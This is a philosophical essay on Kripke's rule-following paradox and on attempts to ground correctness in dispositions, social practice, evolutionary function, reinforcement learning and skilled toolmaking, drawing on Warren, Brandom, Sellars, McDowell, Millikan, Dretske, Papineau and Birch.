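Defenders of dispositions have made most progress with the objections about finitude and error. Their simplest repair is to say that the bookkeeper would give the sum of any two numbers under ideal conditions, with a longer life, a larger memory and no fatigue. Kripke answers that nobody knows what she would say with a vastly enlarged brain. She might go mad, or start to quadd. One could stipulate that the larger brain would let her carry out her intentions about "plus", but the sceptic was asking whether she intends to add or to quadd.

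Jared Warren's version needs no imaginary brain. *Yet Another Victim of Kripkenstein's Monster* (Guardo 2021) explains it using long addition. To add two enormous numbers, one adds the last two digits, writes down the result, carries a one if necessary and moves one column to the left. The bookkeeper could never finish, but she is already disposed to do the small addition in each column. Warren counts these linked dispositions as a *composite* disposition to give the whole sum. Guardo finds this reply to the problem of finitude promising, and it shows that a finite creature can have dispositions that cover sums she would not live to finish.

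Warren deals with errors by restricting which dispositions count. The conditions must be *normal*, meaning that nothing interferes with the person's thinking. Her answer must be *general*, meaning that she gives it in the overwhelming majority of such situations, and *stable*, meaning that she tends to reach it again when she rechecks. If she says 115 late at night but 125 when she is rested and checks her work, then 115 was a mistake. Båve's (2020) version also relaxes the demand for perfect regularity, requiring only that the relevant conditionals about a person be true often enough over a period.

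Berg (2025), in *Problems for 'standard' dispositionalist accounts of semantic content*, doubts that Warren's conditions can do this. People think differently with oxygen than without it, yet nobody would say that oxygen interferes with their thinking. Warren explains this by appealing to the circumstances in which human thinking evolved. Berg is not sure how persuasive this is, but his more serious objection concerns stability. Someone could answer the same question over and over, quadding on every prime-numbered attempt and adding on all the others. She would answer 5 on attempts 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and so on, which makes 25 answers of 5 in the first hundred attempts and 168 in the first thousand, and their share keeps falling towards zero. By Warren's test her answer is a stable 125, although her rule is not addition. Looking at the prime-numbered attempts would distinguish her from an adder,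 but Warren designed the test to disregard a dwindling share of deviant answers because ordinary mistakes follow that pattern.

Guardo raises a different question, which would remain even if Warren could deal with every case of this sort. Suppose the bookkeeper is disposed to say 125 when sober and something else when drunk. She really has both dispositions, so why does only the sober one bear on what she means? If the dispositionalist replies that she gets sums right when sober, he has used the standard he set out to explain. Appealing to "ideal" conditions raises the same problem if they are ideal because they favour correct answers. Guardo says Warren has proved at most that *if* correct use is the use people are disposed to make in normal conditions, then people are not hopelessly wrong about their own words. Anyone who wants to drop the "if" must explain why normal conditions are the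 ones that matter. Guardo thinks this is an ordinary demand. Neuroscientists who identify the storage of general knowledge, such as that elephants have trunks, with states of the neocortex can cite evidence from brain scans and from patients with injuries there. He thinks dispositionalists have nothing comparable.

This demand is fair, but someone might still meet it. Verheggen describes two newer attempts. Henry Jackman argues that meaning depends on a person's use of language as a whole, as interpreted by someone trying to make sense of everything she says and does. Such an interpreter would treat the drunken answer as a mistake because that best fits the rest of her behaviour. James Shaw argues that the bookkeeper means addition because addition is the most regular way of continuing the good answers that she and others have given. Quaddition does look contrived, so his reply has some force.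 But it starts from answers that are already good, so something has to distinguish these from bad ones. Shaw also does not try to explain why anyone should give a particular answer.

### Is meaning normative at all?

Some philosophers have attacked Kripke's "should" because they think that meaning something by a word puts nobody under an obligation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Normativity of Meaning and Content* (2009, revised 2022) reports little consensus on the matter. Everyone accepts that if "green" means green, it applies correctly only to green things. Defenders of the obligation infer from this that a speaker *ought* to apply the word only to green things.

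Critics reject the inference. Wikforss (2001), in *Semantic Normativity*, argues that even if "horse" is true only of horses, it does not follow that anyone should apply it only to horses. Critics hold that "correct" merely sorts uses of a word into two groups, such as the true and the false, and that people's aims determine which they should produce. A thief who tells the police that his getaway car was green, when it was blue, has used "green" incorrectly, but he may have broken no rule of language. Supporters of the obligation also find it hard to state. Nobody could apply "green" to every green thing, so some supporters now say only that a speaker *may* call a thing green if and only if it is green.

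Allan Gibbard defends an ought that does not depend on anyone's aims. He thinks the meaning of "nothing" implies that one ought not to believe both that snow is white and that nothing is white. Boghossian, in *The Normativity of Meaning Revisited*, replies that the norm comes from the nature of belief. Infants and many animals have beliefs but no sentences to accept, so not every norm on belief can be a norm on words.

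Boghossian agrees that correctness does not imply an ought, because someone who means addition and wants to mislead her audience ought to say something false. But he regards correctness as normative, because calling a performance correct measures it against a standard. The belief that the ergot loaf would nourish was incorrect in this sense, however good the evidence for it.

Boghossian also thinks Kripke expected too much from the word "normative". At most, calling meaning normative rules out *defining* it in terms of dispositions. Natural facts could still ground meaning without defining it. And if a dispositional theory appeals to ideal conditions, it might explain correctness by the gap between what a person would say in those conditions and what she actually says. So the contrast between "is" and "ought" can't refute dispositionalism on its own.

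Boghossian sees a harder problem in people's reasons for using words. When the bookkeeper says 125, what she means by "plus" gives her a reason for saying it, and she can in some way see that it does. A bare disposition gives her no such reason. The fact that she would say 125 under ideal conditions doesn't either, since she does not normally know what those conditions are or what she would do in them. Boghossian admits that this problem is not unique to dispositionalism. Philosophers understand fairly well how grasping a word can justify its use when the word has an explicit definition, as "square" does, but few words have one. For the rest, he offers what he calls the merest hint, that understanding "green" gives a person an intuition that the word fits the thing in front of her.

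Normative competence includes acting for such reasons, so this problem bears on it more directly than the dispute about oughts does. Guardo's question also remains however that dispute is settled, because one can ask why sober dispositions matter and drunken ones do not without assuming that meaning obliges anyone to do anything.

### Rules for applying rules

The bookkeeper might appeal to a rule she has in mind. To find x plus y, she says, count out x marbles, count out y more, push the two heaps together and count the result. But she has counted only finitely many heaps. The sceptic suggests that by "count" she has always meant *quount*. Quounting a heap gives the same answer as counting it, unless someone made the heap by joining two others, one of which had 57 or more marbles. In that case the answer is 5. She could explain "count" with another rule, but the sceptic could reinterpret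 that rule's words too.

Kant's medical student, who needed judgement to apply any rule his teacher gave him, faced a regress of this kind. Wittgenstein drew out a more alarming consequence. If following a rule always meant interpreting it, then any action could agree with the rule on some interpretation and conflict with it on another, and it would make no sense to speak of agreement or conflict. He concluded that people must have a way of grasping a rule that is *not* an interpretation, and that it shows in what they go on to do. (Ginsborg, in *Primitive Normativity and Skepticism about Rules* (2011), has developed a reply to Kripke on which a person can take 125 to fit her earlier answers without first grasping a rule.)

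The American philosopher Robert Brandom argues in *Making It Explicit* (1994) that following a rule is not simply behaving regularly, because any finite run of behaviour exhibits many regularities. The bookkeeper's past answers fit addition, quaddition and endlessly many other rules, so whatever she says next will also fit one of them. Regularity alone therefore cannot make any answer a mistake.

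The difficulty remains when other people do the correcting. Suppose a town shuns bakers who sell customers less bread than they paid for. The town's behavior so far fits many regularities, including one in which it shuns these bakers until next Tuesday and spares every baker after that. Somebody still has to say which regularity is the norm. The town may also shun the wrong baker, which would be a mistake even if everyone joined in.

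Kripke's own solution, which he attributes to Wittgenstein, also relies on other people. He accepts that no fact about the bookkeeper alone makes her an adder, but holds that people may *say* she is one when her answers agree with theirs in enough cases. He does not define the right answer as the one that most people give. If he did, a community in which everyone forgot to carry could not be getting its sums wrong.

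The remaining option is to treat her meaning addition as a basic fact that nothing else explains. Kripke thinks this may be irrefutable but calls it "desperate". Her finite mind would have to contain a state that somehow covers infinitely many sums, and she would have to know about this state directly. The problem affects Kantians too, because a sceptic can ask what makes someone's rule for combining impressions that rule and no other. Kant's modern heirs therefore cannot simply take over Kripke's argument. They conclude from it that one cannot explain norms in non-normative terms, and then try to say more about what norms are than that they are basic.

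### Trainers, scorekeepers and upbringing

The American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars (1912–1989) had described a version of the regress in "Some Reflections on Language Games" (1954). If children learned a language by learning to obey its rules, they would need another language in which to understand those rules. In later essays, Sellars avoids the regress by distinguishing what someone ought to *do* from what ought to *be* the case. A clock ought to strike on the hour, but any duty to make it do so belongs to the person who looks after it. Likewise, a child ought to respond to red things with "red", and at first her parents are responsible for bringing this about. They encourage her when she gets it right and discourage her when she gets it wrong, until she responds correctly as a matter of habit.

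The parents know the norm and act on it, while the child at first only conforms to it. They also train her to move from saying "red" to saying "coloured", and from saying "I'll shut the door" to shutting it. Eventually she learns the words people use to criticise what others say, which she can use to criticise her own responses and train someone else. By then she has entered what Sellars called the *space of reasons*, the practice of justifying, and being able to justify, what one says.

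The training is ordinary reinforcement. A psychologist could describe every reward and every change in the child's behaviour, and Sellars would accept the description. But he would add that her first responses count as steps in learning a language because the people training her know what she is supposed to say.

Brandom (2006) develops the same idea for adult speakers. In *Kantian Lessons about Mind, Meaning, and Rationality*, he takes Kant's deepest insight to be that judging differs from what other creatures do because people are *responsible* for their judgements. Someone who says that the animal in the hedge is a fox commits herself to that claim. She must not then call it a rabbit, although her neighbour may, and whether she is right depends on the animal.

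In *Making It Explicit*, Brandom describes conversation as a kind of scorekeeping. When Anna says "That's a fox", Ben notes that she has also committed herself to the claim that it's a mammal, and that she needs a reason if he challenges her. If she says she saw its tail, he may count her as entitled to her claim. If he knows that a neighbour keeps a dog with a similar tail, he may record that she is committed to its being a fox, though he thinks it's a dog. Anna keeps score on him in the same way. So every speaker distinguishes what someone takes to be correct from what is correct, and no score is final, not even the whole community's.

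A parrot can learn to squawk "red" when it sees red things, perhaps as reliably as a person, and a thermostat can reliably switch on the heating whenever a room is cold. But the parrot cannot infer from "red" that the thing is coloured, or withdraw "red" on learning that the light is misleading. According to Brandom, this means that neither the parrot's squawk nor the thermostat's click makes a claim.

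Scorekeepers can also make mistakes, as Ben does if he counts Anna as committed to something that does not follow from what she said. Brandom accepts that scorekeeping is therefore subject to norms itself, so he explains norms in terms of activities that norms already govern. This is informative, much as it is informative to explain checkmate using other notions from chess, but it will disappoint anyone who wanted an account of correctness in terms of causes. Most of the criticism of Kripke's "should" does not apply to Brandom, because Kripke derived an obligation from what a word means, whereas Brandom thinks that words have meaning only because norms already govern their use.

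John McDowell agrees with much of this but thinks it makes the mind look more detached from nature than it is. In *Mind and World* (1994), he traces this mistake to the assumption that whatever is natural must be explicable by the laws of natural science. Aristotle had a wider conception of nature. A child who is brought up well comes to notice that a friend in distress needs help, and this becomes as natural to her as walking. McDowell calls the result *second nature*. It is not supernatural, because humans are born with the potential for it and ordinary upbringing develops it. But understanding why she helps requires seeing what she sees in the situation, which a causal law connecting distress with helping would not show.

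McDowell uses the same idea against the regress of rules. A signpost is a piece of painted wood, and someone who had never seen one would have to guess whether to go the way it points or the opposite way. A walker brought up with signposts sees which way to go without first having to interpret the piece of wood. Her training caused her to see this, but McDowell denies that a causal description of the training would explain what makes that way the *right* one.

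All three philosophers allow that people learn norms, often by correction and reward. McDowell says the least about how this learning works, because he does not think philosophy needs to provide a theory of it. Many readers have found this evasive. Temple (2017), in *Answering Dreyfus's Challenge*, addresses Hubert Dreyfus's demand for a step-by-step account of how conceptual abilities develop from skills that people share with infants and other animals. McDowell and Brandom reject the demand. Temple traces the difficulty to their assumption, inherited from Sellars, that having a concept means having mastered a word. He proposes dropping this assumption. On his view, an animal that can recombine its representations to solve a new problem already has concepts, and the ability to reflect on them comes later. If that is right, Brandom's parrot may be a poor guide to what creatures without language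 can do.

Sellars's account does not explain how the first trainers learned the norms. The child's parents learned them from their own parents, but the first people to correct anyone had no trainers. Sellars recognised the paradox that people could not be people until they had encountered themselves as people, and called it "the last stand of Special Creation". Brandom and McDowell can give Kant's reply to Locke, that such a history answers only the question of fact. But somebody must once have been corrected by creatures that knew no norms, and if her descendants follow norms, a process that began without any standard of correctness eventually produced people who have one.

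## How learning from consequences could create a standard of correctness

If the first people to have norms had no trainers who understood norms, something else must have trained them. Philosophers who hope to naturalise norms think success and failure did. A creature acts, the results feed it or hurt it, and it acts differently next time. These philosophers claim that enough of this feedback, over a lifetime or the history of a species, gives the creature's inner states a standard by which they can be correct or incorrect.

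### What an error signal measures

Suppose a rat can press a lever that releases one pellet of food. In *reinforcement learning*, actions that bring higher reward become more likely, so the rat must keep some record of how well pressing has paid. The simplest mathematical model makes this record a single number, V, the value the rat expects from a press. After each press the model replaces V with

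V + a(r − V)

where r is the reward that arrived and a is a learning rate between 0 and 1. Let V start at 0, let a pellet count as r = 1, and let a = 0.5. The first press takes V to 0 + 0.5(1 − 0) = 0.5, the second to 0.5 + 0.5(1 − 0.5) = 0.75, and the third to 0.875. If the lever then stops working, r is 0 and a single press brings V down to 0.4375.

The difference r − V is the error signal. It makes the model an improvement on Hume's custom, which grows stronger with each repetition, because in the model repetition changes nothing once V equals r. In the late 1960s, the psychologist Leon Kamin trained rats to expect a shock after a noise, then added a light to the noise. The rats learned very little about the light, although it occurred together with the shock many times, because the noise had already led them to expect the shock.

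Surprise is not quite the same as error. Suppose the lever delivers one pellet on a random half of presses, so the best expectation is 0.5. A rat with V = 0.5 gets an error signal of +0.5 or −0.5 after every press, although its expectation is correct. Another rat has V = 1, and its next press happens to deliver a pellet. Its error signal is zero, although it expects too much from the lever. To call the second rat mistaken, we have to assume that V is supposed to match the average number of pellets per press, and the formula doesn't contain that assumption.

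A thermostat also compares a reading with a setting and acts on the difference. In *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, Bennett observes that a single mechanism explains all the behavior that might tempt us to say a thermostat has goals, and that an engineer can describe this mechanism fully without mentioning goals. The same is true of the one-line model of the rat.

In *Interaction and self-correction*, Satne (2014) says that people who correct their own use of a concept apply it, evaluate what they did and modify it. The learning rule's value, comparison and change roughly correspond to these steps, but the rule is missing a distinction Satne also draws, between misapplying a concept and not applying it at all. If John has been adding correctly and suddenly says that 57 plus 124 is 171, he has added wrongly. If he answers at random or shrugs, he isn't adding. Satne argues that causal theories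 cannot draw this distinction without first stipulating which concept John is using. A second mechanism to check the first would not help, because one could ask what the second was checking for.

So the error signal alone does not amount to a normative error. Naturalists need a further fact that makes V an expectation of payout rather than just a changing number. Most look for it in the history that explains why the learner has such a state.

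### Why Dennett thinks selection is unavoidable

Dennett, who raised the problem of the homunculus that reads Hume's ideas, also argues for learning by consequences. In *Why the Law of Effect Will Not Go Away* (1974, reprinted in *Brainstorms*), he says that psychologists must explain intelligence without attributing it to an intelligent Creator or to clever little men in the brain. Darwin met a similar demand in biology by explaining design without a designer. The Law of Effect, the psychologists' principle that rewarded actions tend to recur, explains intelligence in a similar way within one creature's lifetime. The creature produces responses more or less arbitrarily, rewards make some of them more frequent, and the rest die out.

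Dennett claims that any adequate psychology must use some version of this principle. He thinks of learning as redesigning oneself, and asks where the information for the new design comes from. If it all comes from outside, as when a programmer rewires a machine, the machine has not redesigned itself. If the old design already guaranteed the new one, as with an instinct that appears on schedule, the design work happened earlier. In the remaining cases, something arbitrary contributes to the result, and the learner can expect to improve only if it can reject bad contributions. So every genuine learner generates candidates and tests them. Dennett says we can know this independently of psychological research, which is a Kantian claim about learning from experience.

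Dennett does not think that rewards for past behaviour explain everything people do. A man who has never been robbed hands over his wallet when someone points a gun at him. The behaviourist B. F. Skinner would have to suppose that the man was once rewarded for doing something similar, but there is no record of such an occasion and no account of what would make it similar. Dennett proposes that a creature with an "inner environment" can try out an action in its head and drop it if the imagined result is bad. In Karl Popper's phrase, which Dennett borrows, this "permits our hypotheses to die in our stead". This ability to test actions mentally may itself be partly learned.

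Inner testers sound like homunculi again, and Dennett is happy to call them that, provided that each is made up of stupider ones. A designer can divide the task of understanding a question into smaller tasks, and keep dividing those until a part only has to pick the larger of two numbers, which a machine can do. The regress of inner readers ends because each level needs less intelligence than the one above.

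This seems a good answer to the charge that a naturalist must assume an intelligent reader, but it does less to explain correctness. A tester rejects candidates by criteria it already has. In the rat's case, these criteria come from natural selection, which made food rewarding and injury unpleasant. Explaining why useful criteria survived does not yet show that what passes the test is *right*. Dennett does suggest that a state has a meaning because of its normal role in a well-designed system, and Fred Dretske and Ruth Millikan each developed a suggestion of this kind into a theory.

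### States with a job to do

In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Dretske begins with natural signs, such as smoke indicating fire. If there is no fire, the haze over the hill did not indicate one, so natural signs are never false. Dretske uses learning to explain how such signs could give rise to beliefs, which can be false.

A young jay might have a visual state that occurs when a monarch butterfly is in front of it. At first the state has no effect on what the jay eats. Then the jay eats a monarch, which is poisonous, and vomits. From then on, the state makes it turn away. Learning gave the state this effect *because* the state indicated monarchs, so indicating monarchs is now its function. When a viceroy, a different butterfly that looks much the same, triggers the state, the state fails to perform this function and the jay has made a mistake. Dretske thinks that this requires learning by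 the individual. An insect born with the same reflex has its wiring because of what happened to its ancestors, so what its own states indicate does not explain what it does.

Millikan (1990), in *Truth Rules, Hoverflies, and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox*, disagrees with him on this and relies mainly on evolution. A heart pumps blood and also makes a noise. Hearts have multiplied because earlier hearts pumped, not because they made a noise, so pumping is the heart's function. A heart too damaged to pump still has that function but fails to perform it. An organ's function can therefore differ from anything the organ does or is disposed to do, which is the difference that defenders of dispositions had trouble finding.

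Her main example is the male hoverfly, which hovers in place and darts off to intercept passing females. Females are all about the same size and fly at about the same speed, so the male's course depends only on the image on his retina. He must turn by the image's angle minus a tenth of its angular velocity, plus or minus 180 degrees. An image at 60 degrees that moves at 100 degrees a second requires a turn of 130 degrees. The fly need not represent this rule, but he has the mechanism that controls his turns because his ancestors caught females by conforming to it. A blind male has no disposition to conform, but doing so is still one of his biological purposes. If the wind blows a male round to the right heading, his turn matches the rule but he exercises no competence.

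Millikan can therefore describe a case between merely conforming to a rule and following it. The male hoverfly conforms because it has a mechanism that exists to make it conform, but it doesn't regard anything as required.

Individuals can also acquire purposes by learning. A rat that falls ill within a few hours of eating soap will afterwards refuse anything that tastes of soap. Its evolved rule is roughly "if illness followed a food, do not eat that taste again". This rule, together with the fact that illness followed the soap, gives the rat a new purpose, to avoid the taste of soap, which perhaps no rat had before. Millikan says the same of a circus poodle riding a bicycle. The poodle's balancing is no accident, because it uses abilities that evolved to help dogs get food.

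Millikan's theory also explains why a good inference can lead to a false belief. A male hoverfly has two purposes, to turn correctly and to catch a female, and he can achieve the first but fail at the second by intercepting a pebble. Similarly, Millikan thinks people respond to evidence by certain rules as a fallible means of saying what is true. This accounts for both standards that applied to the woman with the ergot loaf. It also implies that people can mean the same thing by a sentence while relying on very different evidence. Millikan's example is Helen Keller, who spoke English although she was deaf and blind.

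### What the bookkeeper's "plus" is for

Millikan uses a similar puzzle about hoverflies to address the bookkeeper's choice between addition and quaddition. If no female's image has ever crossed a male's retina clockwise at between 500 and 510 degrees a second, the males' past successes also fit the "quoverfly" rule, which differs from the hoverfly rule only in that the fly should do nothing at those speeds.

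Millikan answers that the exception played no part in those successes. Her coat keeps her warm because it is fur-lined, not because it is fur-lined *and red*. The explanation doesn't need the colour, and the explanation of the males' successes doesn't need the exception about speed. Even if every male had a blind spot for exactly those speeds, so that his dispositions fit the quoverfly rule perfectly, his purpose would still be to conform to the original rule. He would fail in that purpose whenever a female passed at one of those speeds.

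Natural selection gave the bookkeeper general abilities to form concepts, rather than addition itself, and her arithmetic lessons put those abilities to work. The abilities evolved because they helped people pick up the regularities that mattered to them. When she learned to add, her answers balanced the till because they were sums. The clause "and 5 if either number is 57 or more" contributed nothing to that success. So on Millikan's account her purpose in using "plus" is to add, and answering 125 to 68 plus 57 fulfils it. Even if she were disposed to say 5, that answer would be a mistake. Her purpose also covers numbers too long for her to finish reading, because a purpose can extend beyond what its owner will achieve. Millikan points out that sperm have the purpose of reaching an ovum although very few do.

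Millikan appeals to what caused the successes, and idle clauses caused none of them, so her argument differs from the appeal to simplicity that Kripke had dismissed. She admits that it presupposes a real difference between natural and contrived properties, or between laws of nature and mere regularities. A sceptic who rejects that difference will not be satisfied, but will also have trouble explaining why anything happens.

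The step from flies to arithmetic is harder. Every sum that balanced the till used numbers below 57, so "she gave the sums of small numbers" explains those successes as well as "she gave sums" does. Millikan would reply that "small" is another red lining. That is plausible if her training produced a general procedure such as counting on or carrying, because such a procedure works the same way for numbers of any size. But the reply then depends largely on what people acquire when they learn arithmetic, which Millikan leaves to psychologists. She describes her solution as a rough and broad outline.

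According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2011), Millikan and Kripke agree that people mean plus for "external" reasons. For Millikan, these reasons lie in history, so the bookkeeper cannot find them by looking into her mind, and Millikan thinks nobody should have expected otherwise. Boghossian's difficulty about reasons remains, because a fact about the bookkeeper's ancestors does not give her a reason for saying 125. Millikan has explained how an answer can be wrong, but not how someone comes to give the right answer *because* it is right.

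### Flies, or small dark things?

A frog snaps at flies, and also at lead pellets rolled past it. Where its ancestors lived, nearly every small dark moving thing was a fly. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that nothing settles whether selection favoured snapping at flies or snapping at small dark things, because every snap that fed an ancestor fits both descriptions. If the frog's state is about small dark things, then swallowing a pellet is not a mistake, and a theory meant to explain error seems to eliminate it.

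The hoverfly raises the same question, since he will chase almost anything that makes an image about half a degree wide on his retina. Millikan replies that chasing such things did not, as such, produce offspring; only the chases that ended with a female did. Similarly, small dark things fed frogs only when they were food, so the frog that swallows lead has failed. This reply deals well with properties that merely accompanied the beneficial one, but it is less help with properties that belong to the same explanation. The frog's ancestors swallowed flies, the flies were food, and the food kept them alive, so the object of the snap could be called a fly, food, or something that keeps the frog alive. The difference may not matter to a frog, but a person can believe that something is a fly without believing that it is food.

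Rewards within a lifetime make the problem sharper. Suppose a rat always gets its pellets from the left of two levers, which is also the one under a lamp. In 1972, Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed a version of the learning rule in which the rat adds up the values of all the cues present, and the error changes each value. With a rate of 0.25 for each cue, "left" and "lit" both go from 0 to 0.25, then 0.375, then 0.4375. Their total goes from 0.5 to 0.75 to 0.875, as before, and each settles at 0.5. If the experimenter then moves the lamp to the right lever, the rat values both levers at 0.5, and its past rewards fit "press the left lever" and "press the lit lever" equally well.

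Millikan again answers by asking why the pellets came. If a wire ran from the left lever to the food hopper and the lamp did nothing, the presses produced food because they were on the left, and a rat that now goes to the lamp is making a mistake. I think most people would accept that. But suppose there was no wire, and a student dropped in a pellet by hand whenever the rat pressed the lit lever on the left, without considering what she would do if the right lever were lit instead. Then the cause of the reward doesn't determine whether the correct rule is to press the left lever or the lit one. Further rewards could decide between these two rules, but any finite number of rewards would still fit other competing rules. Millikan's answer sets a standard only to the extent that the source of the feedback distinguishes the cases.

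### A bookkeeper with no past

In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and, by coincidence, producing an exact copy of him. Suppose the lightning copies the bookkeeper instead, and the copy sits down at the till and answers 125. Millikan holds that functions always derive from history, and the copy has none. On this view, her heart does not have the function of pumping, and her "plus" has no purpose that an answer could fulfil, so she would not be wrong even if she said 5. This is hard to believe, especially since a customer could not tell the two women apart.

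Defenders of historical theories usually reply that they are proposing what meaning turns out to be, much as chemists found that water is H2O, rather than analysing the everyday idea of meaning. Their theory therefore does not have to fit our intuitions about freak coincidences. They can add that a perfect forgery of a banknote is not money, although no test of the paper would reveal this. These replies are reasonable when applied to what words mean, but less convincing when applied to competence, because we normally expect two people who would do the same things in every situation, and catch the same slips, to have the same abilities. The two sides disagree partly about whether being able to add depends on history, as being legal tender does, or on how something would behave, as being fragile does.

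On Dretske's theory, the copy might begin to have beliefs after a few days of acting and seeing the results, if her states can acquire functions through her own learning. Millikan's theory does not allow this, because it holds that learned purposes come from learning mechanisms that themselves have an evolutionary history.

In *Nature and Normativity* (2018), Mark Okrent instead bases the first norms on the way organisms maintain themselves. The copy breathes and digests, so lack of food is bad for her whatever her origins. This approach seems to give her some standards at once, though much more is needed to explain how she could mean addition.

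### From what a state is for to what someone ought to think

A rat eats corn, gets an unrelated infection, and refuses corn from then on. If there is nothing else to eat, it will starve. Millikan accepts that the rat is doing what its learning mechanism is for, although this does the rat no good. Millikan (2005) compares the regularities of language to biological norms, rather than making the usual assumption that prescriptive rules govern language. So something can be a norm in her sense without giving anyone a reason to comply.

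In *Normativity and Judgement* (Papineau and Tanney, 1999), a paper by David Papineau with a reply by Julia Tanney, Papineau agrees with Millikan that beliefs get their content from their biological function, but he denies that any "ought" follows. Human knuckles may have evolved for hitting people, he says, but it does not follow that anyone ought to hit people with them.

Papineau derives the "ought" from reasons to care about truth. He takes truth to be a descriptive property of beliefs, like the speed of a car. People ought to tune their engines if they have some reason to care about speed, and they ought to judge in certain ways if truth matters, either morally or because they want it. They then ought to use methods that reliably lead to truth, such as induction and deduction. The bookkeeper ought to answer 125 because that is the true answer and she and her customer need the truth.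 Unlike Kant and Brandom, Papineau does not make norms part of what judging is, so he can allow that infants and animals have beliefs without observing any norms, and that adults often form beliefs by quick habit and take more care when it matters.

Papineau gives the example of an elderly man who avoids evidence about his chances of cancer because it would only upset him. In Papineau's view, the man violates no requirement, not even one outweighed by his peace of mind. This is persuasive about whether he should look for evidence. But if he opens a letter from the hospital, reads that his chances are high, and still believes they are low, he seems to be making a mistake, whatever he wants. Papineau restricts his example to seeking and avoiding evidence, and doubts that people can deliberately refuse to fit their beliefs to evidence they already have. Even if they can't, that psychological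 fact doesn't explain why the letter gives the man a reason to believe his chances are high.

In *Naturalism and the Problem of Normativity*, Turp (2011) makes the related complaint that accounts like Papineau's conflate epistemic reasons with pragmatic ones. The letter bears on whether the man's belief is true, even if he would be better off not knowing.

Papineau also admits that he has not explained every "ought". If the bookkeeper wants the truth and has to check her sum to get it, it follows only that she ought to check *if* she wants the truth, and this conditional "ought" still needs an explanation. He replies that the problem arises for everyone, and for engines as much as for beliefs. This reply is fair, and it answers the charge that judgement poses a special problem for naturalists. But selection and learning then explain only what beliefs are about, while the norms get their authority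 from values that he has not derived from either.

Another of Papineau's examples poses a problem for learning from consequences in particular. A young man learns that people with an inflated view of their own worth tend to be happier and more successful, so he looks for evidence that flatters him. If his new opinion of himself makes him happier or more successful, a rule like V + a(r − V) will strengthen his tendency to think that way, even though the opinion is false. Papineau can still call it false, because he ties truth to what would guarantee the success of the actions a belief prompts, and the actions this belief prompts may succeed by luck or charm. But rewards of this kind will not teach the young man to care that his opinion is false.

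To care about a mistake, a creature must at least be able to respond to it. Dennett retells a story about the wasp *Sphex*, which drags a paralysed cricket to the edge of her burrow, goes in to inspect it, and then comes out to pull the cricket inside. If someone moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she drags it back to the edge and inspects the burrow again. One wasp did this forty times. She kept failing by the standard of getting the cricket underground, but her failures did not change what she did next.

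Okrent therefore separates being subject to a norm from responding to one, and tries to build up the second in stages. An animal that learns by association can give up a response that no longer serves its goals, which the wasp could not do. It can also learn the wrong thing, as the rat did with the corn. Okrent then adds beliefs and desires that have to fit together, which gives him an agent that does something because it is a means to what the agent wants. This agent comes much closer to normative competence than the hoverfly does, since its reason for acting is also the standard for its action. But so far it responds only to whether an action serves its goals. A baker who gives full weight when no customer could notice may gain nothing by it. Okrent turns to social animals, and then to human practices such as carpentry, to account for norms like the baker's.

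## Skill, moral judgement and social norms as things learned from feedback

The one-line model of the rat leaves out two abilities that might help to explain the honest baker. People can use what they learn about how the world works to judge actions they have never tried, and they can learn from how others respond to people's actions.

### Stored values and models

A rat in a maze turns right out of a red room and finds cheese. With a learning rate of 0.5, the value of turning right in the red room goes from 0 to 0.5. Later the rat turns left out of a blue room and arrives in the red one. It gets no cheese for that turn, but the red room is now worth 0.5, so the value of turning left in the blue room goes from 0 to 0.25. A rat can learn a long route this way without storing any information about where the route leads. Computer scientists call this *model-free* learning. The rat stores a value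 for each action in each place and takes the action with the highest value.

A *model-based* learner stores what leads to what. It chooses by predicting where each action would take it and evaluating the result. This takes more memory and computation, and each extra step can introduce a mistake, but it makes the learner more flexible. The psychologist Greene (2017) illustrates this in *The rat-a-gorical imperative* with a standard experiment. Experimenters train a hungry rat to press a lever for food, take it out, feed it until it loses interest in food, and put it back. In some conditions the rat starts pressing again. A model-free rat would do this because it has attached value to pressing itself. A model-based rat would not press, because it would predict food, which it no longer wants.

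The amount of training matters too. If experimenters add something to a food that causes nausea a few hours later, rats with a long habit of eating that food may need several bouts of sickness before they stop, while rats with less training stop sooner.

A model-based rat presses because pressing brings food and it wants food, and it stops when either is no longer true. It therefore comes closer to acting for a reason than the rat that goes on pressing.

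In *Moral Learning*, the philosopher Railton (2017) cites evidence that rats do use models. When a rat that has explored a maze reaches an important fork, activity in its mental map briefly runs down each path. If the rat chooses one arm and does not hear the click of the food tray, the activity can spread down the other arm, and the rat turns round. While the rat rests, activity in the map also runs in directions the rat has never travelled and starts to form short cuts. Railton sees this as an updated version of Hume's view that belief goes beyond the evidence and is then corrected by success and failure.

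### Toolmaking and the feeling that something is wrong

Predicting results is different from having a standard for one's own performance. The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks the two came together in toolmaking. In *Toolmaking and the evolution of normative cognition* (2021), he describes someone guided by a norm as noticing or anticipating departures from it, feeling some pressure to prevent or correct them, and knowing how to do so.

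Birch's main example of skill is the mountain biker Kath Bicknell. She remembers a small rock round the next corner from a practice run, and she adjusts her steering and braking before she reaches it. She has no time to deliberate, but a fixed reflex could not take account of one particular rock. Following Wayne Christensen and colleagues, he concludes that she uses a *cognitive control model*, which represents how changes in her braking or balance would affect this bike on this ground.

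When the ride departs from what the model predicts, it feels wrong to Bicknell, and the feeling is directed at whatever she needs to change. Wittgenstein described an architect who looks at a doorframe and exclaims "Too low! Make it higher!" Bicknell reacts similarly if she takes a corner too fast, brakes too hard or steers too tightly. According to Birch, all the departures that would feel wrong to her together define a correct way of riding, even if she could never put it into words.

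This standard requires more than an error signal. Her prediction may fail because she misjudged the corner or because someone has moved the rock. Birch (2021), in *Refining the Skill Hypothesis*, says that a creature's control model contains a norm only if the creature registers this difference, traces the fault to some part of its technique and feels pressure to change that part. He knows of no evidence that bees do this, although they navigate using internal representations and register errors. His requirement restores the distinction between being surprised and being mistaken, which the one-line learning rule lacked.

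Birch's evolutionary evidence comes from Acheulean handaxes, the symmetrical stone tools that *Homo erectus* first made. Every stone is different, so the maker has to foresee problems and adapt to them. At one site in India, archaeologists found signs that toolmakers roughed out and finished handaxes in different places. Someone who roughs out a stone may not know which small variations will make it impossible to finish, so it helps if everyone keeps to one technique, even where a departure looks harmless. Birch suggests that this favoured people who felt uncomfortable departing from the group's technique. Teaching extended the discomfort to other people's mistakes, because an adult who stopped a learner's bad strike could prevent an injury.

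If Birch is right, the first trainers in Sellars's story only had to be craftsmen to whom a bad strike felt wrong, and they did not need trainers of their own.

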